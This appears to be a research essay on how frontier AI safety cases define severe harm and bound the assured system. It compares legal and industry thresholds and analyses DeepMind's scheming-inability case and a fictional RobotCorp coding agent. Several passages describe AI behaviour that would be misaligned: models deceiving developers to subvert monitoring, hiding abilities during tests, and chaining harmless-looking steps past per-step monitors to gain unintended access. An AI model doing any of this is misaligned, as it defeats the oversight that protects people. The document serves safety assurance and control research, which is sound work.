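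| Anthropic's draft federal bill, as reported | More than 50 killed or injured | Over $1 billion in damages | Not reported | Threat results from the model | Biological weapon; cyberattack; loss of human control | Not reported | "Imminently"; no number |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number | No number | No | Risk specific to high-impact capabilities | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies | Risks not specific to those capabilities | Optional in the tiers |
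| OpenAI, version 2 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Not stated | Meaningful increase in risk | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | None stated | None |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Not stated | Directly caused by the model, and would not have happened without it | Misuse; autonomous action | None stated | None |
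| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Significantly harm humanity" | No number | Refers to "incidents" | Heightened risk if there are no mitigations | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | None stated | None; one threshold uses expected harm |
| Buhl and colleagues, research scope | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions, economic or environmental | Not stated | Not stated | Not limited | None stated | None in the definition |

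### How far apart the lines are

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as the state laws' for casualties and 200 times as high for financial damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did $5 billion of damage would be far above the state laws' thresholds but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI is also subject to California's law, so it has to work with both definitions.

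The gap probably matters less for capability thresholds than these ratios suggest. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon might contribute to an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 6,000, and no current test of the model's abilities could distinguish the two. A threshold that OpenAI derived from the higher line may therefore cover much of what the lower line covers. The gap matters more in a safety case, where the main claim is about outcomes. The claim that a system will not cause 51 serious injuries needs much more support than the claim that it will not cause thousands of deaths.

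The causal standards also differ. Suppose trained chemists use a model to solve one difficult step in making a weapon, which they would have solved themselves a month later. The model may well have contributed materially to the attack, but under Anthropic's 2023 wording the attack would not count, because it would have happened anyway. The test in Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, is also demanding, since it depends on how far the AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The first version of New York's law was also narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

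Whether a model makes a difference also depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. The state laws disregard information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. Under any of these baselines, a developer cannot argue that its model adds no risk because a competitor's model already gives the same help. Otherwise, each developer could point to the others in its safety case, and no model would count as dangerous.

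### What a single line leaves out

All three state laws require a single incident, and none defines "incident". If criminals used a model to steal $20 million from each of 60 companies over a year, a court might treat the thefts as one incident or as 60. Only as one incident would the $1.2 billion total count toward the damage threshold. Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to fit under these laws. If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, it could cause more deaths than a bomb without any event that an investigator could date.

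The list of routes also excludes some large, sudden harms. On a plain reading, an AI system that killed 200 people through an ordinary mistake while staff supervised it would fit none of the three routes, because it would not have helped with a weapon, evaded control or acted without human oversight. Even without oversight, it's doubtful that an accident would count, because the listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Yet the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case concluded that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm. A developer who copied the legal definition into a main claim would exclude that possibility, perhaps without noticing.

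Political and social harm falls outside the state definitions unless it also leads to casualties or property damage. If a government used a model to rig an election and nobody was hurt, the loss would count as zero under those definitions. The EU's approach covers such a case because signatories must consider harmful manipulation and effects on society as a whole. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI's three tracked categories don't include manipulation. The broader definitions are less precise. Two inspectors can agree more easily on whether 51 people suffered serious injuries than on whether a disruption to political order was significant.

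The state laws also cover some harm below the threshold for catastrophic risk, because they require developers to report any "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a frontier model qualifies if it causes any death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert monitoring also qualifies, even if nobody is hurt, if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports come after the event, and the assessments that the laws require in advance concern only catastrophic risk.

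A single threshold for severe harm can also distort priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance per year of an incident that kills 40 people, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1,000. The smaller incident accounts for four expected deaths a year and the larger for one, but a safety case with a threshold of 50 deaths would cover only the larger. Very large disasters may deserve extra weight, for instance because a society recovers from them less easily. A developer who relies on such a reason should state it, because the threshold alone doesn't justify leaving out the smaller incident.

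### Graded scales in older standards

Older safety standards avoid some of these problems by sorting harms into several grades. The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has four severity categories. A hazard belongs to a category if it could lead to any of the results listed in its row.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
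| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

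Engineers then assign each hazard a probability level, from "frequent" to "improbable", with a further level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard with a "remote" probability gets the risk level "serious", and so does a marginal hazard that is "frequent". Small, common harms can therefore receive the same risk level as large, rare ones. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

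ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades injuries from S0 to S3. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the person will probably survive, and S3 injuries that are fatal or that the person may not survive. Engineers also rate how often people are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 to E4, and how hard it would be for the driver or someone else to avoid the harm, from C0 to C3. Together, the three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development work must be. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding them up. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only normal quality management. For example, a fault that could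 kill (S3) in everyday driving (E4) and that drivers could hardly control (C3) is ASIL D, but it would be ASIL C if most drivers could control it (C2).

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used these three factors to judge its criticality. In ISO 26262, severity affects the result by degrees, so a moderate harm still leads to some requirements. A developer with a single threshold for severe harm has to treat every harm below it as out of scope.

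Most of the grades in AI developers' policies rank what a model can help someone do, rather than how many people would be hurt. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" work this way, as do the four levels from low to critical in Microsoft's framework. Meta's framework comes closer to a severity scale, since the passages that METR quotes distinguish medium-impact from high-impact biological and chemical weapons.

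Developers couldn't adopt the older scales unchanged, because the top grades don't distinguish between the larger harms that the AI definitions cover. A crash that kills one driver and a pile-up that kills 80 people are both rated S3, and both would count as "catastrophic" on the US military's scale. A scale for frontier AI would need further grades above one death, perhaps at 50, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, with a lower tolerable probability at each step. The main claim would then be split into one claim for each grade. This would take more work, and the probabilities would be rough because there is little data on AI disasters. But even rough figures would show how much risk of a 40-death incident the developer would accept, which none of the AI definitions in force requires it to state.

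## What goes wrong when a safety case leaves severe harm undefined?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to refute one of its steps with past accidents, two of which they considered especially clear. Whether either accident refutes the step depends on how large a loss counts as severe, and the safety case gives no figure. Without that threshold, it is also hard to list the ways the system could go wrong or decide how much evidence is enough. A developer and a regulator can also accept the same sentence but interpret it differently.

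### Two accidents, three thresholds

Phuong and colleagues compare the model with human staff and claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The claim has no exceptions, so a single counter-example would refute it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two accidents in its main text. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but this is a rough estimate, and the headline of the news story they cite gives it as up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers argue that neither accident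 required anyone to hide anything. In each, one bad change got past ordinary controls and into a system where it could do great damage. An appendix adds the Société Générale case but gives no figure for the loss.

The review mentions no deaths in either accident, so only the money matters here.

| Threshold for severe harm | Knight Capital (over $460 million) | CrowdStrike (about $2 billion or more in the UK) |
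|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the top category of the US military standard | Severe | Severe |
| $1 billion, the reviewers' own definition | Not severe | Severe |
| Hundreds of billions, OpenAI's definition | Not severe | Not severe |

Under the reviewers' definition, the CrowdStrike accident refutes the claim about human staff but the Knight Capital accident does not, although the reviewers present them as equally clear counterexamples. Neither accident refutes the claim under OpenAI's definition. The UK figure excludes losses in other countries, but worldwide losses would have to be about 100 times that figure to reach $200 billion.

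Under the higher threshold, the accidents would no longer rebut the claim, but they would still weaken the support for it. Phuong and colleagues rely on the idea that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs. Both accidents were mistakes, but an employee could have submitted the same change deliberately and called it a mistake. Google DeepMind would then have to explain why a control failure that can lose $460 million can't lose $1 billion. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate the loss would have passed $1 billion after 98 minutes. The losses might have slowed, or the firm might have run out of money first. But in this case, a $1 billion threshold may only separate a quick response from a slow one.

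The main claim has the same problem. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a coding agent inside Google, had caused an outage like CrowdStrike's. Google DeepMind could have said either that this refuted its claim or that the harm was not severe, and the safety case would not have contradicted either answer. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. The same argument applies to setting how large a harm must be to count as severe.

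### Leaving the threshold to society

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't put a figure on "severe harm", on the grounds that the term is meant to separate two ways of managing risk. A developer can release a system, observe any lesser harms and fix what went wrong, but waiting to observe severe harms is unacceptable, so the developer has to take precautions beforehand.

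Google DeepMind's paper describes only the two ends of the scale. It doesn't count harms that happen regularly as severe, which excludes a fatal self-driving car crash because cars with human drivers also crash regularly. It does count the permanent destruction of humanity. It leaves anything in between for society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide.

A good argument for this position is that a company that sets the threshold also decides which losses other people may have to bear without any precautions. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators are the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable. The paper by Shah and colleagues also sets out a research approach, and researchers can choose problems without knowing whether the threshold is 100 deaths or 1,000.

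But a developer can state a threshold for its own safety case without imposing it on society. Saying that the case covers single incidents that kill more than 100 people, rather than just "severe harm", tells the public what the developer examined and lets them object that the figure should have been 50. A developer that doesn't want to choose a figure can use the one in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, which were passed after Shah and colleagues wrote.

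The lower end of the scale has a different flaw, because it depends on how often a harm happens rather than how bad it is. If outages the size of CrowdStrike's became regular, they would no longer count as severe under this definition, even though each did as much damage as before. For this reason, safety engineers normally assess probability and severity separately and combine them only to calculate risk.

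### Deriving hazards from losses

Once a developer has decided which harms matter, it has to work out how the system could cause them. One established method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. The method has four stages:

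1. The analysts list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, without mentioning causes or components. They draw the boundary of the system and list the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. They map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback the controllers receive. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For each command that a controller can give, they ask whether it could create a hazard in any of four ways: if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
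4. They work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

The analysts record which losses each hazard could lead to, and which hazards each unsafe command could create, so all the later work depends on the list of losses. In Mylius's demonstration, only an AI company suffers losses, which include stolen intellectual property, lower productivity and damage to its reputation. He concentrates on the loss of intellectual property, so his main example of a hazard is an agent that sends confidential data out of the company. This focus suits his purpose, but it would be a poor way to find out how the same agent could contribute to 1,000 deaths. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security.

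STPA can start without an exact figure for severe harm. "Mass casualties from a single incident" would be enough to begin deriving hazards, whether the threshold was 100 deaths or 1,000. Analysts need a figure later, when they decide which hazards are serious enough to keep and argue that their list is complete. "Severe harm" is too vague even for the first stage, because it doesn't show whether financial losses or political manipulation count.

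Analysts also need to know the system's boundary before they can state a hazard. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which could apply to almost anything. In STPA, a hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. To use this definition, analysts have to know what belongs to the system and what belongs to the environment.

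At Knight Capital, for example, if the system is only the trading code, the hazard is that the code contains an error, which is true of most software. The live connection to the market is then part of the environment, which the engineers don't control. If the system is the firm's whole trading operation, the hazard is that faulty code can send live orders, and engineers can prevent that. STPA turns each hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it, so the constraint here would be that faulty code must not be able to send live orders. The engineers could then look for ways to enforce it, such as a limit on the number of orders per minute.

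Drawing the boundary around a bare language model is even less useful than drawing it around a piece of trading code. The model only produces text, and almost any text could contribute to a disaster in a bad enough environment. A list of hazards for the model alone would either be endless or contain only the entry "the model might produce the wrong text".

Mylius finds that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. The reviewers found the same in Google DeepMind's safety case. It describes three routes to harm (sabotage of code, research and decisions) as informal narratives. It includes no log of hazards with their causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that the three routes cover everything.

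Mylius cites a pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to examine the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and Google estimated that finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is weak evidence that STPA would find the important hazards of a frontier model, because the estimate is Google's own and concerns ordinary software. But the study suggests that a first attempt would take a large developer very little effort.

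### Capabilities and hazards

Safety cases for frontier AI usually start from what a model can do, such as deceive its overseers or help someone make a biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues argue that they should start from hazards instead.

A dangerous capability can exist without a serious hazard, and vice versa. Suppose a model can write programs that break into power stations. That ability creates little hazard if the model runs on an isolated computer and nobody copies its output, but a serious one if the model has a network connection and a power company's credentials. The staff involved in the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents needed no unusual ability to do great damage, because they had access to an important system and the controls on it failed. A developer that looked only for dangerous capabilities would overlook hazards of this kind.

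Feakins and colleagues also object that focusing on catastrophe leaves out smaller-scale harms that a misaligned model could cause. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which could reinforce prejudices or cause psychological harm. A developer may reasonably exclude such harms from a case about catastrophes, but it can do so openly only if it has defined how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

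Their criticism is correct, but their own illustration makes a similar mistake. They break the claim that a system has no catastrophic impact into two "hazardous events": capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. But the ISO/IEC definition they quote requires an event, and a capability isn't one. The event would be something like the model giving a user a workable plan for a nerve agent. If specialists in safety engineering can make this mistake, the distinction must be hard to maintain for a general-purpose model, which people can use in so many settings that its capabilities seem to be the only constant.

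Koessler and colleagues defend the use of capabilities on practical grounds. They distinguish *capability thresholds* from *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the probability of an attack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In theory, risk thresholds are better because risk is what people care about. But to estimate risk, a developer has to know how many people would attempt an attack, what resources they have and how well society would defend itself. Testing a model's capabilities takes much less guesswork, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers most often use capability thresholds to decide which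 risks to accept.

There is a reasonable defence of capability thresholds, but a safety case that uses them still needs to define severe harm. Koessler and colleagues want developers to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A developer would first decide how probable and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It would then model the paths from a capability to that harm and look for the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. Without a defined harm, the developer can't take the first step, and nobody can tell whether any capability threshold it sets is too strict or too lax.

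A common measure of harm also lets developers compare different dangers. A developer that expresses both cyber and biological risks in expected deaths or dollars can set the two capability thresholds at a similar level of risk. Without a common measure, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other.

Defining the harm is only part of this work. OpenAI defines severe harm with figures, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gives OpenAI's framework only 10% for stating a risk tolerance in terms of scenarios and probabilities. Even so, an outsider can ask whether a model below OpenAI's thresholds could contribute to thousands of deaths, while the corresponding question about Google DeepMind's thresholds has no definite meaning.

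### How much evidence is enough

The car industry's ASIL ratings are one example of *safety integrity levels*. As Feakins and colleagues describe the practice, engineers assess the risk, choose the level that the system must reach, and calculate how far its safeguards have to reduce the risk. If nobody has defined the harm, engineers don't know its severity and can't start this process. The reviewers could not tell how good the evidence in Google DeepMind's case needed to be, because the case had neither a risk target nor a criticality rating.

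A developer that hasn't defined severe harm doesn't know which risk targets from other industries to compare. Koessler and colleagues collected several such targets. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 10^-9 per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 10^-6. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year, depending on the industry and the country. Those limits differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so defining the harm isn't enough to set the target.

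The scope of the harm matters as well as its size. The US space industry used to have separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each of 30 × 10^-6. It replaced them with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three. The total is about the same, since 3 × 30 × 10^-6 = 0.9 × 10^-4, even though the new figure looks more than three times as lenient. A probability in a safety case is similarly hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know how many kinds of harm it covers.

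The 30 million years without an incident that a yearly target of 10^-7 requires come from a short calculation, which works for any target. Suppose a system has a probability p of causing severe harm in each year of operation, and the years are independent. The probability that it runs for n years without causing any is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05, so that a record this good would occur only one time in twenty:

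(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A target of p therefore requires about 3/p years without a single failure.

| Target | Operation without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 3,000 years |
| 10^-6 a year, the most lenient limit in the survey for accidents with 1,000 deaths | 3 million years |
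| 10^-7 a year, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch | 30 million years |
| 10^-9 per flight-hour, US aviation | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 10^-11 a year, the strictest limit in the survey | 300 billion years |

The definition of harm affects both the target in this calculation and what counts as a failure. A trading system with Knight Capital's history has no failures if the threshold is a $1 billion loss, and one if it is $100 million.

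A developer that runs 30 million copies of a model for a year can't count this as 30 million years of operation. If the claim covers all the copies together, as it should when the concern is whether any of them causes a disaster, the year counts as only one trial. Even if the claim is about a single copy, the formula assumes that copies fail independently, but copies with the same weights share the same flaws. Millions of ordinary conversations reveal very little about an unusual situation in which every copy would fail.

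The record also becomes less useful over time, because developers keep changing their models and results for one version don't guarantee anything about the next. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike, whose update broke a product the company had previously validated. A scheming model might also behave well until it had a good opportunity to do otherwise. The reviewers therefore argue that tests for stealth will only work for so long, because a model that is stealthy enough will defeat them. And a developer that collected the evidence through real use would expose the public to the harm it was trying to rule out.

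Engineers of conventional systems face the same limit and, according to the reviewers, combine tests with other evidence, such as formal analysis, the reasons behind the design, checks on how the developers worked, and independent assessment.

An inability argument spares the developer the 30-million-year wait if every route to severe harm requires stealth and the model has none. But the result is only as certain as the claim that every route requires stealth, which CrowdStrike puts in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 95% sure of this claim and has proved that its model lacks stealth, and that the probability of severe harm is 1% a year if the claim is wrong. The overall probability is then at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, which is 5,000 times the target of 10^-7. Further tests of stealth can't reduce it. The developer would need better support for the claim,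 or safeguards that work even if it is wrong.

### False precision

One objection to figures like these is that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI to several decimal places, and Koessler and colleagues take it seriously. There is little data on past incidents, estimates of rare disasters are unreliable in any field, and people may not have thought of some dangers yet. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies involve outside assessors and have different people estimate the separate steps of an attack. They advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

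The objection holds for probabilities but not for the definition of harm. A developer that claimed today to have shown a yearly risk below 10^-7 would deserve little trust. But a developer needs no data to define severe harm as "a single incident that kills more than 100 people", because the definition is a choice rather than an estimate. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since an incident with 99 deaths is hardly better than one with 101, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. Critics need a clear definition of "severe harm" to examine any claim about its probability, whether that probability is precise, rough or purely verbal.

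Leaving the harm undefined can also make the required evidence unlimited. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. They suggest that the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) solves this problem, because it lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

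But ALARP alone doesn't help with an infinite harm, because any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable and no cost is disproportionate. The version that Koessler and colleagues describe avoids this by adding fixed limits on probability. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it, and below a lower limit it is acceptable without further measures. The cost-benefit comparison applies only between the two limits. A regulator could set such limits for extinction separately from those for an incident with 100 deaths. With a single undefined category of "severe harm", the two would have to share limits.

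### When author and reader accept different claims

Google concluded in its model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. A Californian official could take "severe harm" to mean an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An engineer used to the US military's categories might think of a single death. A reader who knew the paper by Shah and colleagues would think of something that significantly harms humanity. All three could accept Google's conclusion and might never discover that they understood it differently. If they did, it would probably be after an accident, when each would have reasons to insist on a particular reading.

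Different readings of "severe harm" also call for different amounts of evidence. Small accidents are usually more common than large ones, so tests that give good grounds for ruling out a disaster affecting all of humanity may be far from adequate for ruling out a single death. An official who approved the system based on those tests would be accepting a risk of smaller accidents that nobody had assessed.

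The reviewers avoided this confusion by publishing their own definition. However, their CrowdStrike example refutes the claim that staff under ordinary oversight can't cause more than $1 billion in losses, which Google DeepMind never made in those terms. Google DeepMind could therefore reject the refutation without disputing any facts about the outage.

Readers can also disagree about what a harm is measured against. Risk managers have traditionally looked at the total risk remaining after safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many AI organisations instead use *marginal risk*, the difference from some baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyberattacks cost the world $500 billion a year and a new model raises the total by 1%. A developer could call this a small increase, while a reader thinking in absolute terms would see an extra $5 billion in losses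 every year. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

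## What belongs inside the system being assured?

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on a well-specified system boundary, such as that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. An AI system has no such obvious boundary. Prompts, tools and working habits shape what the model does, so Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the model's safety apart from the system around it. Someone therefore has to decide how much of those surroundings to include in the assured system, meaning everything whose behaviour the safety case covers.

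### From a bare model to a deployed system

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a payment program. The model by itself can only turn a prompt into text, so other parts have to do the rest.

One piece of software assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the engineer's request and the relevant files. The scaffolding sends the prompt to the model, reads the reply, passes on any command it contains, and calls the model again with the result until the job is finished. A memory store keeps notes for later tasks. When the model outputs a command to edit a file or run a program, a tool gateway carries it out if the access rules allow it. Monitors check for suspicious actions, logs record what happened, and an incident-response procedure sets out what to do after an alarm. One person assigns the work, another reviews it, and someone needs the power to stop it.

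Developers group these parts in different ways. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. "Harness" is another word for scaffolding, but its meaning varies even within one company. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools as part of the harness, along with the loop that calls the model, context management and the guardrails. If a safety case covered "the model and its harness", a reader could not tell whether it covered the tools.

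*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a more exact definition, dividing a deployed system into eleven components in four layers. The last two columns of this table show what each component can contribute.

| Component | Layer | To capability | To control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who assigns the task | Human governance | Sets the goal and supplies information | Can keep the task narrow |
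| Person who reviews or intervenes | Human governance | Feedback that improves the work | Can reject work, revoke access or shut the system down |
| Scaffold | Orchestration | Joins small steps into long tasks | Can pause for approval between steps |
| Prompt and context assembly | Orchestration | Tells the model about its task and setting | Can state limits and withhold information |
| Memory and state | Orchestration | Carries knowledge between sessions | Little, unless someone restricts what it keeps |
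| Language model | Inference | Produces the plans, code and text | May refuse harmful requests |
| Policy and access control | Control and execution | Each permission extends the agent's reach | Blocks whatever the rules forbid |
| Tool gateway | Control and execution | Runs code and acts on other systems | Gives the developer a point at which to stop an action |
| Safety monitors | Control and execution | None | Detect suspicious behaviour |
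| Logs | Control and execution | None, unless the agent can read them | Give reviewers and investigators a record |
| Escalation and incident response | Control and execution | None | Turns an alarm into action |

Most components appear in both columns, so a developer can't put "the capable part" inside the boundary and treat the rest as protection. The reviewers describe how the parts could combine to cause harm. Prompts reveal a few details of the company's network, and memory retains them between sessions. The scaffold then links a series of file reads and configuration changes until the agent has access that nobody meant to give it. Each step is harmless on its own, so a monitor that judges one step at a time raises no alarm.

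The people are the least developed part of the model. The reviewers distinguish three roles (assigning work, reviewing it and intervening) but then combine the last two in a single component. Someone who reviews the work can easily be unable to intervene. For example, an engineer who spots a problem at night may have no authority to take the agent offline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring and intervention as separate flows of information. Even a reviewer with authority may lack the time or evidence to use it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations measure "reviewing power" rather than count completed reviews, for example by setting minimum review budgets and checking that reviewers can override the system.

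The eleven components also describe only a system in operation. They don't include the training that produced the model, the servers that host it or the products its code ends up in. A safety case may need to cover any of these.

### Assure it, rely on it or leave it out

Once the developer has listed the parts, it can treat each in one of three ways. One such part might be a monitor that a coding agent's developer buys from another company.

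To *assure* the monitor, the developer supports a claim about it with evidence, such as the share of planted attacks it catches. To *rely on* the monitor, the developer states an assumption, for instance that the vendor will keep it running and tell customers before changing it. The argument fails if the assumption is false, so someone should be responsible for checking it. To *exclude* the monitor, the developer leaves it out of the argument and takes no credit for anything it catches.

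A safety case that excludes a part that only restrains the agent is cautious, because the real system then has more protection than the argument requires. But it is reckless to exclude a part that adds capability unless the deployed system also lacks it. For example, a safety case that leaves out memory does not show that an agent with memory is safe.

An assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe three cybersecurity tests in which agents running on Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. If isolation had been part of the assured system, someone would have had to produce evidence of it, and trying to reach an outside address from a test machine would have exposed the error.

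### Where RobotCorp draws the line

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a complete example of a system boundary. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the review of Google DeepMind's case. In the example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which share workspaces with people in places such as car factories.

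The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. RobotCorp treats the surrounding parts and risks as follows.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Assured | Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has configured it, with the company's scaffold and permissions; checks on the code it writes; features of the robots that limit the damage from bad code; monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems |
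| Relied on | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied; the internet and wider network; RobotCorp's corporate functions; laws and regulators; the person who makes the decision |
| Left to other safety cases | Harm from human malice; harm from the agent's honest mistakes |

The last row lists types of harm, not parts of the system. RobotCorp's claim covers these harms, but the argument about them belongs in other documents that Barrett and colleagues did not write. The company allots half of its tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000 to malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, so three quarters of that risk depends on the unwritten documents. That is acceptable in a research exercise, but a real decision-maker would have to ask for them.

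Gemini 2.5 appears in two rows because RobotCorp assures the configured agent but only relies on the supplied model. The division makes sense because the two rows call for different evidence. RobotCorp can plant faults in code and count how many its checks catch, but it can't find out how Google trained the model or whether the model hid some of its abilities during Google's tests.

Most of the argument is therefore designed to hold even if the supplied agent is hostile. RobotCorp assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as its best reviewer, has read the whole codebase, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. Automated tools, running where the agent can't alter them, check every change. Two people review each change that affects safety, and they don't see the agent's own explanation on the first pass. If bad code still gets through, physical limits on the robot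 don't depend on software at all. (A further branch, inherited from Google DeepMind, argues that the agent is unable to scheme. Barrett and colleagues expect to delete it.)

This design leaves at least three things unsupported. The first is how capable the adversary is. "At least as well as the best reviewer" sets a minimum, but RobotCorp's testers can only plant attacks they can invent, and a high catch rate against those wouldn't show much about an agent far more capable than they are. Google is in a better position to measure the agent's capability.

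RobotCorp also needs to know which model it is using. Its rule is that after any change to the model version, scaffold or permissions, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the agent passes the checks again. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may update a model without notice. RobotCorp can't apply its rule to a change it doesn't know about, so it relies on Google to announce changes or let customers stay on a fixed version.

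The remaining gap is memory, which is inside the system boundary but isn't one of the three things that trigger a new check. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers, even if its configuration stays the same. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends treating lasting memory as a "privileged boundary", where each entry has a source and an expiry date and can be revoked. RobotCorp could do this, or it could add a fourth trigger that requires a new check when stored memory reaches a given amount.

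RobotCorp is responsible for the supplied agent because its claim covers any harm the configured agent causes, whatever the origin of the fault. If a flaw from Google's training leads to a worker's death, RobotCorp's claim is false, even though the base agent was outside the boundary. A company doesn't have to prove things about a part it puts outside the boundary, but it is still responsible for the consequences if that part fails.

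RobotCorp can't rely on Google to answer the question either, because Google DeepMind's published safety case assumes Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The safety case's threshold for severe harm is also 100 times RobotCorp's limit, if one accepts the reviewers' figure of $1 billion. So neither company has made an argument about the supplied agent that RobotCorp could use.

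### One session, one instance or the whole fleet

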